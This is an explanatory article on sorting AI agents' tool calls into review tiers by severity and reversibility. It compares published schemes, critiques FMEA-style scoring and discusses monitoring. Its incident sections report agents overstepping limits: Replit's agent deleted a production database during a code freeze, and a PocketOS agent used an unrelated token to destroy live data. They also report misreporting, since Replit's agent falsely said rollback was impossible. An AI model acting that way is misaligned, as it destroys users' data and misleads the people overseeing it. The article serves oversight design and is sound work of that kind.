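# Sorting AI agents' actions by possible damage to decide which need review

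## What it means to sort an agent's actions into tiers

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a shell, a browser, an email account or a payment system. Companies now let agents run commands, send messages, move money and change live systems. Many of these actions do no harm even when the agent gets them wrong, but a few can cause damage that no one can undo. The people who deploy agents therefore commonly sort actions into tiers, based on how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. They let the agent take lower-tier actions freely and require a check before the rest.

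"Agent" has no settled definition. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and instead describes agents as commonly planning with some independence and acting over several steps towards a user's goal. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* counts a system as an agent only if it controls the workflow, which excludes a simple chatbot that only answers questions.

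An agent handles support tickets for an online shop. A customer writes that her parcel never came and that she wants a refund and her account closed. The agent reads the ticket, looks up the order, drafts a reply, sends it, refunds $40 and deletes the account. Each step is an action, meaning one tool call with its exact arguments. A tier is a class of actions that all get the same treatment. The four possible treatments are to run the action, run it and log it for someone to read, hold it for review, or refuse it.

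Reading the ticket and the order changes nothing, so the agent can do both without review. It can also draft a reply, since nobody outside the shop sees the draft. The agent can't recall the email after sending it, but a clumsy message to one customer calls for only an apology, so the shop could reasonably let the agent send it and keep a log. The $40 refund can also run with a log. A $4,000 refund should need review even though the agent would issue it with the same tool, which is why the definition of an action includes the arguments. Deleting the account destroys the order history, so a person should review that first. If the agent misreads a filter and tries to delete every account with an open ticket, the system should refuse.

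IMDA describes how Tencent, the Chinese technology company, applies the point about arguments in its coding agent, CodeBuddy. A developer may have approved a command that fetches documentation from one site. If the agent later runs that command with a second command added that writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can require new approval.

Much of the sorting relies on two further terms, severity and blast radius. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened, leaving aside how likely it is. Blast radius is how much harm an action can do if it is wrong, and to how many people or systems. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), deputy chief information security officer at the AI company Anthropic, calculates blast radius as scope times severity. Scope ranges from one file to the whole organisation, and severity from an anomaly to a true incident. He offers this as a quick calculation,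 and it can hardly be more than that because neither factor has a unit. It can still distinguish between cases. For example, deleting one customer account and deleting ten thousand are equally bad for each customer affected, and differ only in scope.

Review is a check by a person or a separate model that can stop an action before it runs. A sign-off is a review in which a named person approves the action. A log that a manager reads afterward is useful, but it isn't review because it can't stop the action.

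If the shop reviewed every action, a person would have to read every order lookup, the agent would save little labour, and the reviewer would soon be approving requests without reading them. IMDA judges continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. If the shop reviewed nothing, one misread filter could affect ten thousand accounts.

### Three published schemes

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, recommends three tiers in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a page of its guidance for customers who build agents. Microsoft's table has four tiers and appears in *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries*, a training unit on coding agents that work in GitHub, the code-hosting service. Singapore's IMDA wrote its governance framework for companies in general and leaves the number of tiers to them. The framework also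 includes case studies, and the one from the automation company Dayos gives a complete tiering scheme for an agent that handles internal IT tickets.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Tiers | What each tier triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Impact and reversibility of the action | 3 | *Autonomous*: runs. *Notify*: runs, and the operator knows. *Approve*: waits for explicit human approval |
| Microsoft | Where the change lands, how easily someone can reverse it, how fast it reaches users or systems | 4 | *Low* (documentation, formatting): full automation. *Medium* (dependency updates, safe refactors): pull request and required checks. *High* (infrastructure, workflow changes): approval by the code's owners, stronger checks. *Critical* (production deployment, production secrets): explicit reviewers and audit evidence |
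| IMDA | Impact and likelihood for the whole use; then four triggers for single steps | Not fixed | Human approval for high-stakes, irreversible, atypical or user-defined cases |
| Dayos, in IMDA | Severity, reversibility, feasibility of human oversight | 3 | *Tier 1*: agent acts, with audits every two weeks. *Tier 2*: engineer signs off first. *Tier 3*: agent does not act |

The AWS scheme requires approval for any action that is high-risk or irreversible. Read literally, this means a person must approve every outgoing email, because a sent email can't be taken back. The support agent would need approval even to tell a customer that her parcel is late. AWS doesn't say how small an irreversible harm must be to go without approval, so a company that adopts the three tiers has to set its own threshold.

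AWS is much more specific about enforcement. The customer writes the tiers as rules in Cedar, a policy language, and a gateway between the agent and its tools applies them before each action runs. An automated filter first removes actions that clearly break policy, so people see mainly the ambiguous cases. The reviewer gets a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the history of the run. If the reviewer does not answer in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default.

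Microsoft gives more weight to where an edit is made. Editing a README file, which describes a code project, has almost no effect, but an edit of the same length in the folder that holds the project's automated workflows can change how every later version is built and released. Microsoft therefore treats the workflow, infrastructure and security folders as high risk by default, and calls them "small diff, big consequence" areas.

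Microsoft also advises teams to distrust narrative explanations of risk and to route plans by a machine-readable rating. Its sample workflow reads a single field from the agent's plan. If the field is "low", the plan runs, and any other value sends it to an environment set aside for approval. This reduces the table's four levels to two, so a medium-risk change, which needs only a pull request and checks under the table, now waits with the critical ones. That errs on the side of safety, but taking the rating from a plan the agent itself produced does not. An agent that wrongly labels its plan "low" exempts it from review unless an independent rule, such as the default for sensitive folders, overrides the label.

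Singapore's minister for digital development launched the IMDA framework at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to the ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. IMDA asks a company to work in two passes, first rating the whole use by impact and likelihood. Impact depends on factors such as tolerance for error, access to sensitive data, whether the agent can write or only read, and how easily its changes can be reversed. Likelihood depends on the agent's freedom to choose its own steps, the complexity of the task and exposure to outside content.

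In the second pass, the company marks the points at which a person must approve an action. The triggers include high-stakes and irreversible actions, as in the other two schemes, and also "atypical" actions, which a company can't identify from a list of action types. In IMDA's example, an agent picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. Choosing a route is a routine action, but choosing one that long is atypical. IMDA also lets users set their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount, and suggests denying by default any new kind of action that no approval policy covers.

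Dayos, for example, scored every type of IT ticket before launch. Tier 1 covers password resets, access requests and status inquiries, which make up 60% of tickets. The agent proposes a fix and the user confirms it. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer signs off. The agent does not touch the last 10%, which covers production deployments, security changes and permission changes. These shares are the company's own figures, and the case study gives no error rate for any tier. The company's claim that no Tier 1 mistake does lasting damage also looks too strong, because someone wrongly given access will still know what they read after an administrator revokes it.

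The schemes use similar labels but sort different things. AWS sorts actions, Microsoft sorts changes by type and place, and Dayos sorts tickets, each of which may take several actions to resolve. OpenAI's guide for builders recommends rating each tool's risk as low, medium or high according to whether it has write access, how reversible its effects are, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Rating tools is the least work, since a company has perhaps a dozen of them, but it puts a $40 refund and a $4,000 refund in the same tier unless someone splits the tool or adds a rule about amounts.

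### Permissions set a ceiling

Tiers determine what happens when an agent tries to do something its permissions allow. *Agent approvals & security*, OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes permissions and approval as separate settings. The sandbox mode sets permissions by limiting the files and networks the agent can reach, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. Users can combine the two freely. For example, Codex can run with read-only access and never ask, or with write access to one project folder and ask before going outside it. IMDA makes the same distinction, calling the agent's permissions its action-space and the rules for when it must ask, in part, its autonomy.

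Permissions also determine which actions are sorted into tiers. Codex's optional reviewer agent sees only requests that already need approval, such as those that would cross the sandbox boundary, and everything inside the boundary proceeds without review. The reviewer can approve low- and medium-risk actions when policy allows, requires sufficient user authorisation for high-risk ones, and denies critical ones. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's principle for its own use of Codex, which is that everyday low-risk actions should proceed without friction and higher-risk ones should stop for review.

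If an agent has no legitimate need for a dangerous action, removing the action is better than reviewing it. Clinton advises companies that fear losing a production database to remove the delete verb from the agent's tools, so that no reviewer has to catch a deletion. If an agent reads untrusted web pages, he recommends letting it draft emails but requiring human review before anything goes to outsiders. He cautions that an agent with a browser or a command line could still delete the database through an engineer's browser, even if its own tools don't include deletion.

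Clinton also describes an agent that did something new without exceeding its permissions. His team had built it to help with security incidents. It could read production logs, post in Slack, the workplace chat service, and draft a report, but it could not change code. In November 2025 the team replaced the underlying model with a newer one and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the root cause before any human had arrived and messaged a second agent, which could write code, to ask for a fix. A person reviewed the change before it went live. Posting in Slack had sensibly been a low-tier action, but once an agent that could write code was reading the channel, a post could lead to a code change.

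### The EU AI Act sorts uses

The European Union's AI Act also uses the phrase "high-risk", but applies it to a whole system based on its intended use, so the label stays the same from one tool call to the next. According to the law firm Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a system is high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, a toy or a vehicle, or if it serves a listed purpose, such as employment decisions, credit scoring or insurance pricing. Systems in the second group are exempt if they pose no significant risk of harm. The Act also covers agents, although it does not define them, as the European Commission confirmed in answers that the law firm ECIJA reported in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026).

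A recruitment agent can be sorted both by its purpose and by its individual actions. Hiring is among the Act's listed purposes, so the agent can be high-risk even if it only reads a CV. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, keeps human checkpoints at stages such as shortlisting and final selection, because a mistake there can lose a candidate the job. By contrast, the online shop's agent answers support tickets, which is not one of the purposes Skadden names, but it can delete ten thousand accounts.

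Legal classification and tiering also treat human involvement differently. The European Commission issued its non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) in May. The law firm Arthur Cox reads them to mean that having a human in the process does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose. In a tiering scheme, the designer is deciding whether to involve a human, and Dayos includes the feasibility of oversight in its scoring criteria. Splitting a system into parts does not change its legal class either. When agents feed data to a system that makes decisions, the Commission treats the combination as one system, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026). Wilson Sonsini gives the postponed deadlines as December 2027 for the listed purposes and August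 2028 for regulated products.

### What the designer has to decide

A tiering scheme has to address five questions about an action, and the published schemes cover them unevenly. One is how bad a mistake would be. Engineers were asking this about machines long before agents existed, in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), and every scheme above includes it in some form. Another is how reversible the action is. AWS, Microsoft and IMDA all ask this, but none specifies who must be able to undo the action or how quickly.

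One consideration in sorting an action is how predictable its effects are. A $40 refund will move $40, but a cleanup script the agent has just written might remove three files or three thousand. A scheme that sorts by impact therefore needs a person or a system to estimate the impact before the script runs. Microsoft's sample workflow takes that estimate as given. Another consideration is how far the user has authorised the action. The customer in the example asked for her own account to be deleted, which authorises that deletion and no others. Of the schemes discussed here, only Codex's reviewer makes the user's authorisation an explicit condition for a risky action.

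Tiering schemes also differ in who checks the riskiest actions. AWS and Microsoft have a person review actions in their top tiers before they happen, Codex can use a model instead, and Dayos doesn't let the agent do that work at all.

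## How engineers score failures, and what carries over to agents

Sorting an agent's actions by possible damage requires judging how bad a mistake would be. Engineers have had a written procedure for such judgements since 1949, when the US military issued MIL-P-1629, which told contractors how to list the ways a system could fail and rank them by their consequences. Engineers now call the method failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). NASA issued its own version for the Apollo programme in 1966, and one for civil aviation followed in 1967. Ford brought the method to car making in the 1970s, after the controversy over the safety of its Pinto. The US military revised its procedure in 1980 as MIL-STD-1629A and cancelled it in 1998, though military and space engineers still use it widely. Hospitals took up FMEA in the early 1990s.

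### The procedure

A team begins by writing down what each part of a system has to do. It then lists each part's failure modes, the specific ways it can stop doing its job. For example, a seal in an aircraft's brakes might leak between two hydraulic channels. The team traces the effects from the part up to the whole system. In this case, pressure drops in the main brake hose, the left wheel does not brake, and the aircraft slows poorly and drifts to one side of the runway. The team also looks for causes, such as a deformed seal or a surface scratched during assembly.

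The team then scores each failure mode on how serious, likely and hard to detect it is, and acts on the worst ones. For the brake seal, it might require a second, independent hydraulic channel. It then rescores the failure mode, because the change should have made the failure rarer, milder or easier to catch.

Engineers can keep rescoring failures while a system is in use. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident-driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a service where staff filed 304 incident reports between September 2022 and mid-December 2023, of which 133 were relevant to the FMEA of its treatment process. The service could also calculate incident rates because it knew how much work it had done. Staff filed 34 reports about treatment delivery over 58,313 treatment sessions, or about six per 10,000 sessions.

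The military version of the method, which adds an analysis of how critical each failure is, sorts severity into four categories. One edition of MIL-STD-882, the US military's standard for system safety, counts a failure as catastrophic if it could cause a death or a loss above $1 million, and as critical if the loss would fall between $200,000 and $1 million. Marginal and negligible failures come below that. Engineers who have failure data for their parts can also calculate a criticality number for each failure mode:

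C = λ × α × β × t

λ is the rate at which the part fails, α is the share of those failures that take this particular form, β is the probability that this form of failure leads to the harm in question, and t is the length of the mission. Handbooks supply some of these values. One gives α for a relay, an electrical switch, as 0.55 for failing to trip, 0.26 for tripping when it shouldn't and 0.19 for a short circuit. The other figures in this example are made up. If the relay fails once in a million hours, the mission lasts ten hours, and a failure to trip causes the harm half the time, then C is 0.000001 × 0.55 × 0.5 × 10, or just under three in a million. The multiplication makes sense because every factor is a real quantity, so a part that fails twice as often has twice the λ.

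Teams without such data can use a simpler score, the risk priority number (RPN). They rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three, for a score between 1 and 1,000. A detection rating of 10 means the failure is hardest to catch.

### Why the product misleads

An agent that works on a company's database and writes its weekly reports could fail in the two ways below. The scores are illustrative.

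| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent drops a production table, deleting live customer data | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |
| Agent misformats an internal report | 3 | 7 | 5 | 105 |

A team that works down the list by RPN will fix the report formatting before it protects the customer data.

The trouble is that the scales are ordinal, as Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*. The scores give an order and nothing more. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, as multiplication assumes. An arbitrary choice of label can therefore decide the ranking. If the team in the example had given the misformatted report a severity of 2 instead of 3, it would still be far below the dropped table's 9, but the report's RPN would fall to 2 × 7 × 5 = 70 and the dropped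 table would rank first.

Shebl and her co-authors also describe several objections by Bowles, an earlier critic of the RPN. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as RPNs. Many of those can come from several combinations of ratings, and 24 combinations give 72, the dropped table's score. One of them, 1 × 8 × 9, could describe an agent that often gives temporary files untidy names without anyone noticing. The product also responds unevenly to small changes. Both 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 equal 192, but one more point of severity adds 64 to the first and only 24 to the second.

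In practice, a severe failure can get a lower RPN than a milder one. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes how a team at a UK cancer centre scored 36 ways lung radiotherapy could go wrong. Treating the wrong patient got the maximum severity, but the team judged it rare and easy to catch, so its RPN was 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. Coaching a patient's breathing when the patient could have breathed freely got the highest RPN, 5 × 8 × 10 = 400.

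Gilmore and Rowbottom combined the scores differently, subtracting 1 from each and writing the three digits side by side, with severity first. Treating the wrong patient became 911 and rose to joint third, while the breathing error became 479 and left the top ten. The same method gives the dropped table 813 and the misformatted report 264. Because it doesn't multiply the scores, it uses them only as ranks. The drawback is that occurrence matters only when two severities are equal, so a failure of severity 7 that happens daily ranks below one of severity 8 that may never happen.

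The car industry moved in the same direction in 2019, when the US and German industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook. Teams that follow it still give the three scores, but they look up the combination in a table that returns a high, medium or low priority for action. The table weighs severity first, then occurrence, then detection. A severe failure can still get a low priority if the team scores it as rare and easy to catch, so a wrong estimate of how often the failure will happen can lead to the wrong priority.

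### Whether the scores predict harm

Shebl and her co-authors ran one of the few direct tests of FMEA. Two hospital teams each analyzed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, and the researchers compared the results with three years of incident reports. Nine of the 22 relevant incidents were of kinds that neither team had listed. Seven of those nine were omitted doses, the most common problem in the reports. For the other 13 incidents, the teams' severity and probability scores did not correlate significantly with the ratings in the incident database.

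That is weak evidence against the scores. The correlation coefficients were 0.42 for severity and 0.77 for probability, and the sample was so small that a real relationship could easily have failed to reach significance. The two sets of ratings also measured different things. Staff who reported an incident had seen what happened to the patient, usually little or no harm, while the FMEA teams may have scored the worst that could happen. The gap in the lists is harder to dismiss. Gilmore and Rowbottom also found one. Their team had not foreseen 13 of the 38 incidents that staff reported over two years, though none of the 38 was worse than minor.

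### One action, several failures

FMEA teams score failure modes, while the schemes from AWS, Microsoft and others score actions or changes. One action can have several failure modes. For example, the online shop's support agent might email the wrong customer, promise a refund that the shop doesn't owe, or include someone else's address. The severity would range from an awkward apology to a privacy breach. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a framework for checking agents' behaviour, has separate labels for how an agent failed, what harm could result and what caused the risk. Its 14 failure modes include incorrect tool parameters, inaccurate information and unauthorised disclosure, and a single email could fall under all three.

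By convention, FMEA scores a failure by its worst potential consequence. If a designer applied this to "send an email" as a type of action, every email would go in the top tier, since any email could leak a secret. The designer could instead score each email by its actual recipient and contents. This would separate a delivery update from a message with a customer list attached, but a person or a program would have to read every email.

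*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) defines a failure mode in a way that fits tiers better, as the set of incidents that one concrete guardrail would detect or prevent. Under this definition, an email and a refund sent to the wrong customer could belong to the same failure mode, if a single check of the recipient against the support ticket would stop both. A designer could then group actions by the check they need as well as by the damage they might do.

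Some failures never appear as actions. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a system that generates test environments to find out how agents fail, found agents that planned an action without carrying it out and agents that treated a handover to a human as completion of the task. A reviewer who sees only proposed actions cannot catch either. The hospital teams also overlooked an omission, the dose that nobody gave. An ordinary FMEA can list "fails to operate when required", but a scheme that sorts actions has no place for an action that was never taken.

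### A list made in advance

An aircraft brake has a fixed set of parts, so a team can work through all of them, but a coding agent may write a command that no one has run before. In their review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) conclude that FMEA becomes speculative where a system has no history of failures and often misses unexpected interactions between components.

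*ProbeAgent* gives an idea of how long the list for agents might be. It derives 536 failure descriptions from 1,244 explained failures in 347 generated environments, about one for every 2.3 failures. At that rate, the list is far from complete. But the count depends on how finely the developers divided failures, and each description specifies an error in the context of its task.

Broader failure categories look more stable. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) checked 800 records of agents doing research tasks for 45 failure patterns and found 12,712 instances. It covered eight combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model as an agent. Four patterns were in the top ten for every model. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) found that each model's mix of failure types varied by less than 2–3 percentage points across three software frameworks. An analyst could therefore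 write a useful short list of broad failure types before deployment.

Neither result shows that such a list would be complete. An audit against 45 fixed patterns counts only those patterns, so it reveals little about other failures. If the mix of failures depends on the model, as *GuardianAgentBench* concludes, a company that changes models has to estimate the frequencies again. After a model upgrade, Clinton's incident-response agent began asking another agent for code fixes, a behaviour that a list made before the upgrade would have missed.

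Language models can help identify more failure modes. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, had specialists use four models to propose failure modes for a radiotherapy planning tool. Younus and colleagues describe work in which ChatGPT found failure modes that human analysts had missed, but they also report that language models score severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently.

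### Frequencies, detection and undoing

The occurrence score represents a failure rate, which can't be calculated without a total to divide by. The radiotherapy service could divide its reports by 58,313 sessions. Companies rarely publish how many tool calls their agents make, so a news story about a deleted database shows that the failure can happen but not how often. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) use incident accounts only to classify causes and decline to calculate rates from them.

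Even when the miles driven are known, it can be hard to tell whether self-driving cars are improving. Pan and his co-authors analysed 479 occasions on which test cars in California left autonomous mode, along with the miles each company's cars had driven. Waymo's cars at first seemed to be improving slightly, with an estimated monthly change of −0.021 and a standard error of 0.011. But the monthly counts varied more than the simple model allowed. Correcting for this raised the standard error to 0.016, and the trend was no longer distinguishable from zero.

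Detection is easier to study. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), researchers planted faults in the tools that agents were using. The agents noticed a problem in 91.3% of trials where the tool returned an explicit error message, but in only 58.8% of trials where it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so some of the apparent detections were probably luck. A team could use figures like these to give silent data errors a worse detection score than timeouts.

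But detection helps only if it comes in time. Someone will notice a missing production table within minutes, so the failure's detection score in the illustration above was a moderate 4, which lowered its RPN even though noticing the loss doesn't restore the data. For a physical product, detection often means catching a fault in testing before the product reaches a customer. The comparable moment for an agent's action is before the tool call runs, so a designer who carries over the detection scale should score only detection at that point.

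Classic FMEA has no separate score for reversibility, such as whether someone can restore the data, so it is reflected in the severity score. The MIL-STD-882 severity categories, for example, list irreversible severe environmental damage as catastrophic and reversible environmental damage that breaks the law as critical. FMEA teams can also record a safeguard such as a backup and rescore the failure. That works for one company's database, but a general list of tiers has to cover companies with hourly backups and companies with none. The same command can deserve different severities at different companies, so the agent schemes have good reason to ask about reversibility separately.

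### FMEA for AI systems

Researchers have adapted the method to AI in several ways, but most of these adaptations don't produce testable numbers. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) is an early list of failure modes, which it describes as a living document that may be incomplete. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses FMEA among the safety methods researchers have considered for AI, and describes it as fairly reductive because it examines a system component by component.

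*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example of scoring a failure mode without data. The failure mode is deceptive alignment, in which training rewards an AI system for outputs that trick its human reviewers. The example rates severity as catastrophic, occurrence as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection as extremely low, and concludes that the criticality is extreme. "Low but non-zero" could mean one in ten or one in a billion. The conclusion rests almost entirely on the severity and detection ratings. The example uses it only to justify further measurement and mitigation, which is reasonable.

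Pan and his co-authors leave scores out of their AI-FMEA table, which lists failure modes with their causes, warning signals and controls. For unsafe actions by an agent, the causes include excess permissions, a mistaken target and having no way to roll back. The signals include an attempted destructive call, and the controls include an independent gate that checks actions before they run. A designer can use the table as a checklist, but it doesn't rank the failure modes.

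Other works do assign severity. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates agent failures by scope, reversibility, the agent's autonomy at the time and how detectable the failure is before harm occurs. It says the ratings are its authors' illustrative judgements and have not been empirically validated. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading how mature an agent is, gives each of 40 capabilities a fixed high, medium or low severity, based on the harm that a weakness in it could cause. Its scoring rules once had a flaw similar to the RPN's: the absence of a high-severity control such as least privilege (giving an agent only the permissions it needs) could not lower the agent's score. A later version fixed this. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a language model reads the record of an agent's run and scores each error from 0 to 10. Because this scoring happens after the damage,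 it can help evaluate an agent but cannot be used to hold back an action.

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, went furthest in applying severity categories. They adapted the four MIL-STD-882E levels to an agent system that checks accounting documents for an audit. Findings at the top two levels go to a person, marginal ones are sampled periodically, and software handles negligible ones. In 220 runs on synthetic documents, the system's monitors produced 10,453 findings. The rules sent 243 of them to people, which cut the number a reviewer would have to read by a factor of 43.

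The reduction is real, but it doesn't show that the reviewers got the right findings. Of the 243, 220 came from one monitor that fired on every run because the simulator had counted hidden system files as documents. The researchers had also planted one error in each of 100 sets of documents, but the monitors' output looked the same with and without the errors because the system was misreading almost everything. The designers had set a severity level for each monitor beforehand, and every finding took the level of the monitor that raised it. Because all the documents were synthetic, nobody could check whether findings rated more severe led to more harm.

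### Ranking by severity alone

Boston and colleagues planned to weigh severity, probability and exposure together, but a single synthetic test bed could not supply the last two, so they routed findings by severity alone. There is a good case for doing the same with agents' actions. Ordinal scores are enough to rank actions, and a scheme that uses only the ranking never has to multiply them. People can often tell that deleting customer accounts is worse than misformatting a report without knowing how often an agent does either.

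Occurrence also matters less to a reviewer than to an FMEA team. The team needs to know which failures will come up so it can decide where to spend its design budget. A reviewer sees an action only after the agent has proposed it. The reviewer still doesn't know whether that action is a mistake, which affects whether the review is worth doing.

Pan and his co-authors approximate risk as the probability of a violation times the average severity of violations. They note that severity among agents is heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Their formula shows when it is safe to rank actions mainly by severity. Suppose, with invented figures, that one database command in 10,000 destroys $2 million of data, for an expected loss of $200 per command, and that one report in ten needs a $5 correction, for an expected loss of 50 cents per report. Even if the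 true rate for the database command is one in a million, its expected loss is $2, still four times that of the report. When the severities are that far apart, a poor estimate of frequency does not change the order.

Ranking actions by severity alone can put them in the wrong order when severities are close together. A slightly wrong email that goes out 10,000 times can do more damage than one badly wrong refund, but the refund would rank first. Severity ratings can also be unreliable. In Gilmore and Rowbottom's study, team members first scored 34 failure modes separately, and on half of them their scores differed by more than five points on at least one of the three scales. If that scale were severity, a gap that large could move an action from the bottom tier to near the top. The radiotherapy team settled its scores in a two-hour meeting. A company can hold a meeting like that once to agree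 its tiers, but not for every new command an agent writes.

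## Which actions can be undone

The published schemes sort actions by reversibility as well as severity. But calling an action "reversible" is of little use until a company knows whether anyone can restore the earlier state, who can do it, how long they have, and what it will cost.

Suppose the online shop's support agent deletes the wrong customer's account. The support staff can't restore it, but the database administrator can recover it from last night's backup if she acts before the shop discards that backup in a week. The recovery will take her an hour, and the customer will lose this morning's order.

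### Grades of reversibility

Some actions can be undone exactly by a second action. If an agent moves a file to the wrong folder, it can move the file back, and nobody loses anything unless someone needed the file in the meantime.

Restoring from a backup replaces the current state with an older copy. This usually requires someone with more access than the agent has, and it erases good changes along with the bad one.

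Compensation leaves an action's effect in place and makes up for it. If a shop's agent charges a customer twice, the shop can refund the second charge, but the refund won't cancel the overdraft fee her bank took in the meantime. Sending a correction after a wrong email is also compensation.

Other effects have no remedy. The shop can't recover a file after deleting the only copy, and it can't make a stranger forget a customer's address.

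Even a complete restoration doesn't give customers back the time they lost during an outage. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) recounts how a coding tool at Amazon decided to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. Recovery can also take so long that it isn't useful to call an action reversible. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, erasing months of work. If the raw footage survives, the editors can cut the season again, but not before the release date.

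### Four hard cases

How far a sent email can be undone depends on what it contains, as its severity does. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether an agent's action can be undone before the action runs. The system gives every outbound message the lowest possible score, the same as an action that permanently uses something up. That score is right for an email that contains another customer's address, but too strict for one with the wrong delivery date, because a second email can correct the date before the customer acts on it.

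If an agent posts a password in a public channel, the owner can change it within minutes. This stops anyone from using the old password later, but it doesn't undo what someone already did with it, such as copying the customer list. Changing the password therefore only compensates for the leak, and it helps less the longer the owner takes to find out. An owner who used the same password for five accounts has to change all five.

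A sender can fully undo some payments by recalling them within an hour. After that, the sender has to ask the recipient for the money, and the recipient may refuse. Devvret Rishi, who manages AI at the security and data-recovery company Rubrik, says in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that one-way transactions such as bank transfers are harder to undo, as are actions outside a company's own systems. The recall period also helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. If a manager reads the agent's payment log each morning, she will see a wrong payment made at 3 p.m. too late to recall it. A company that wants to put such payments in the "run and log" tier has to read the log at least hourly.

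A read-only query changes nothing, so there is nothing to restore, and POLAR therefore leaves read-only tools unscored. But the result of a query can still leak. If the shop's agent looks up a customer's address and then pastes it into an email to someone else, a scheme can still catch the mistake when the agent sends the email. Some reads, however, send information out themselves. An agent fetching a web page can put the customer's details in the URL, and whoever runs the site will receive them. A designer therefore has to ask where the result of a read will go and what the request contains. An undo test covers neither, and Kang and colleagues state that their score measures recoverability, not overall safety or user authorisation.

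### Replit: a deletion that looked permanent

People have also misjudged reversibility in practice, and two deletions show errors in opposite directions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit. Replit's agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. By SaaStr's account, after nine days of work the agent deleted the live production database, which held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes, and Fortune (2025) reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze".

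The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature did not work for databases. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July, a day after he announced the deletion, saying that the rollback had worked. Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, listed database changes among the things a rollback covers.

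Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible" in a post that SFist (2025) reproduced. He said Replit had started to separate development databases from production ones automatically. A spokesperson, Patrick Purvis, later told IT Brew that the agent had hallucinated when it told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. To fix this, Replit had the agent search the company's documentation. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that they would enforce a code freeze.

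Later retellings have blurred why the agent made up 4,000 user records. Huang writes that it did so to cover the damage, but The Register lists the fictional database as a separate error and places Lemkin's complaints about fake data before the deletion.

Wrongly calling an action irreversible before it runs usually leads to one unnecessary review. The same error after the action has run can lead to data loss, because a user who believes it may stop trying to recover the data and start rebuilding over the original. SaaStr says that the agent's false claim nearly prevented the recovery. An agent's own account is therefore not a reliable basis for deciding whether its mistake is permanent.

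### PocketOS: a deletion that took the backups with it

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. In April 2026, one of its agents hit a credential mismatch while working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. It acted as if the damage would be limited, but the volume held the company's live data. The founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, an account of the incident, about 30 hours later.

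The agent needed an access token, a string of characters that a program uses to identify itself, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, without knowing that it could also delete volumes. Railway deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, Railway stored a volume's backups inside the same volume, so the deletion erased them too. The most recent backup he could recover was three months old.

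Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model produced the text afterwards in answer to a question. The evidence for the command and the token is stronger, because Railway confirmed both.

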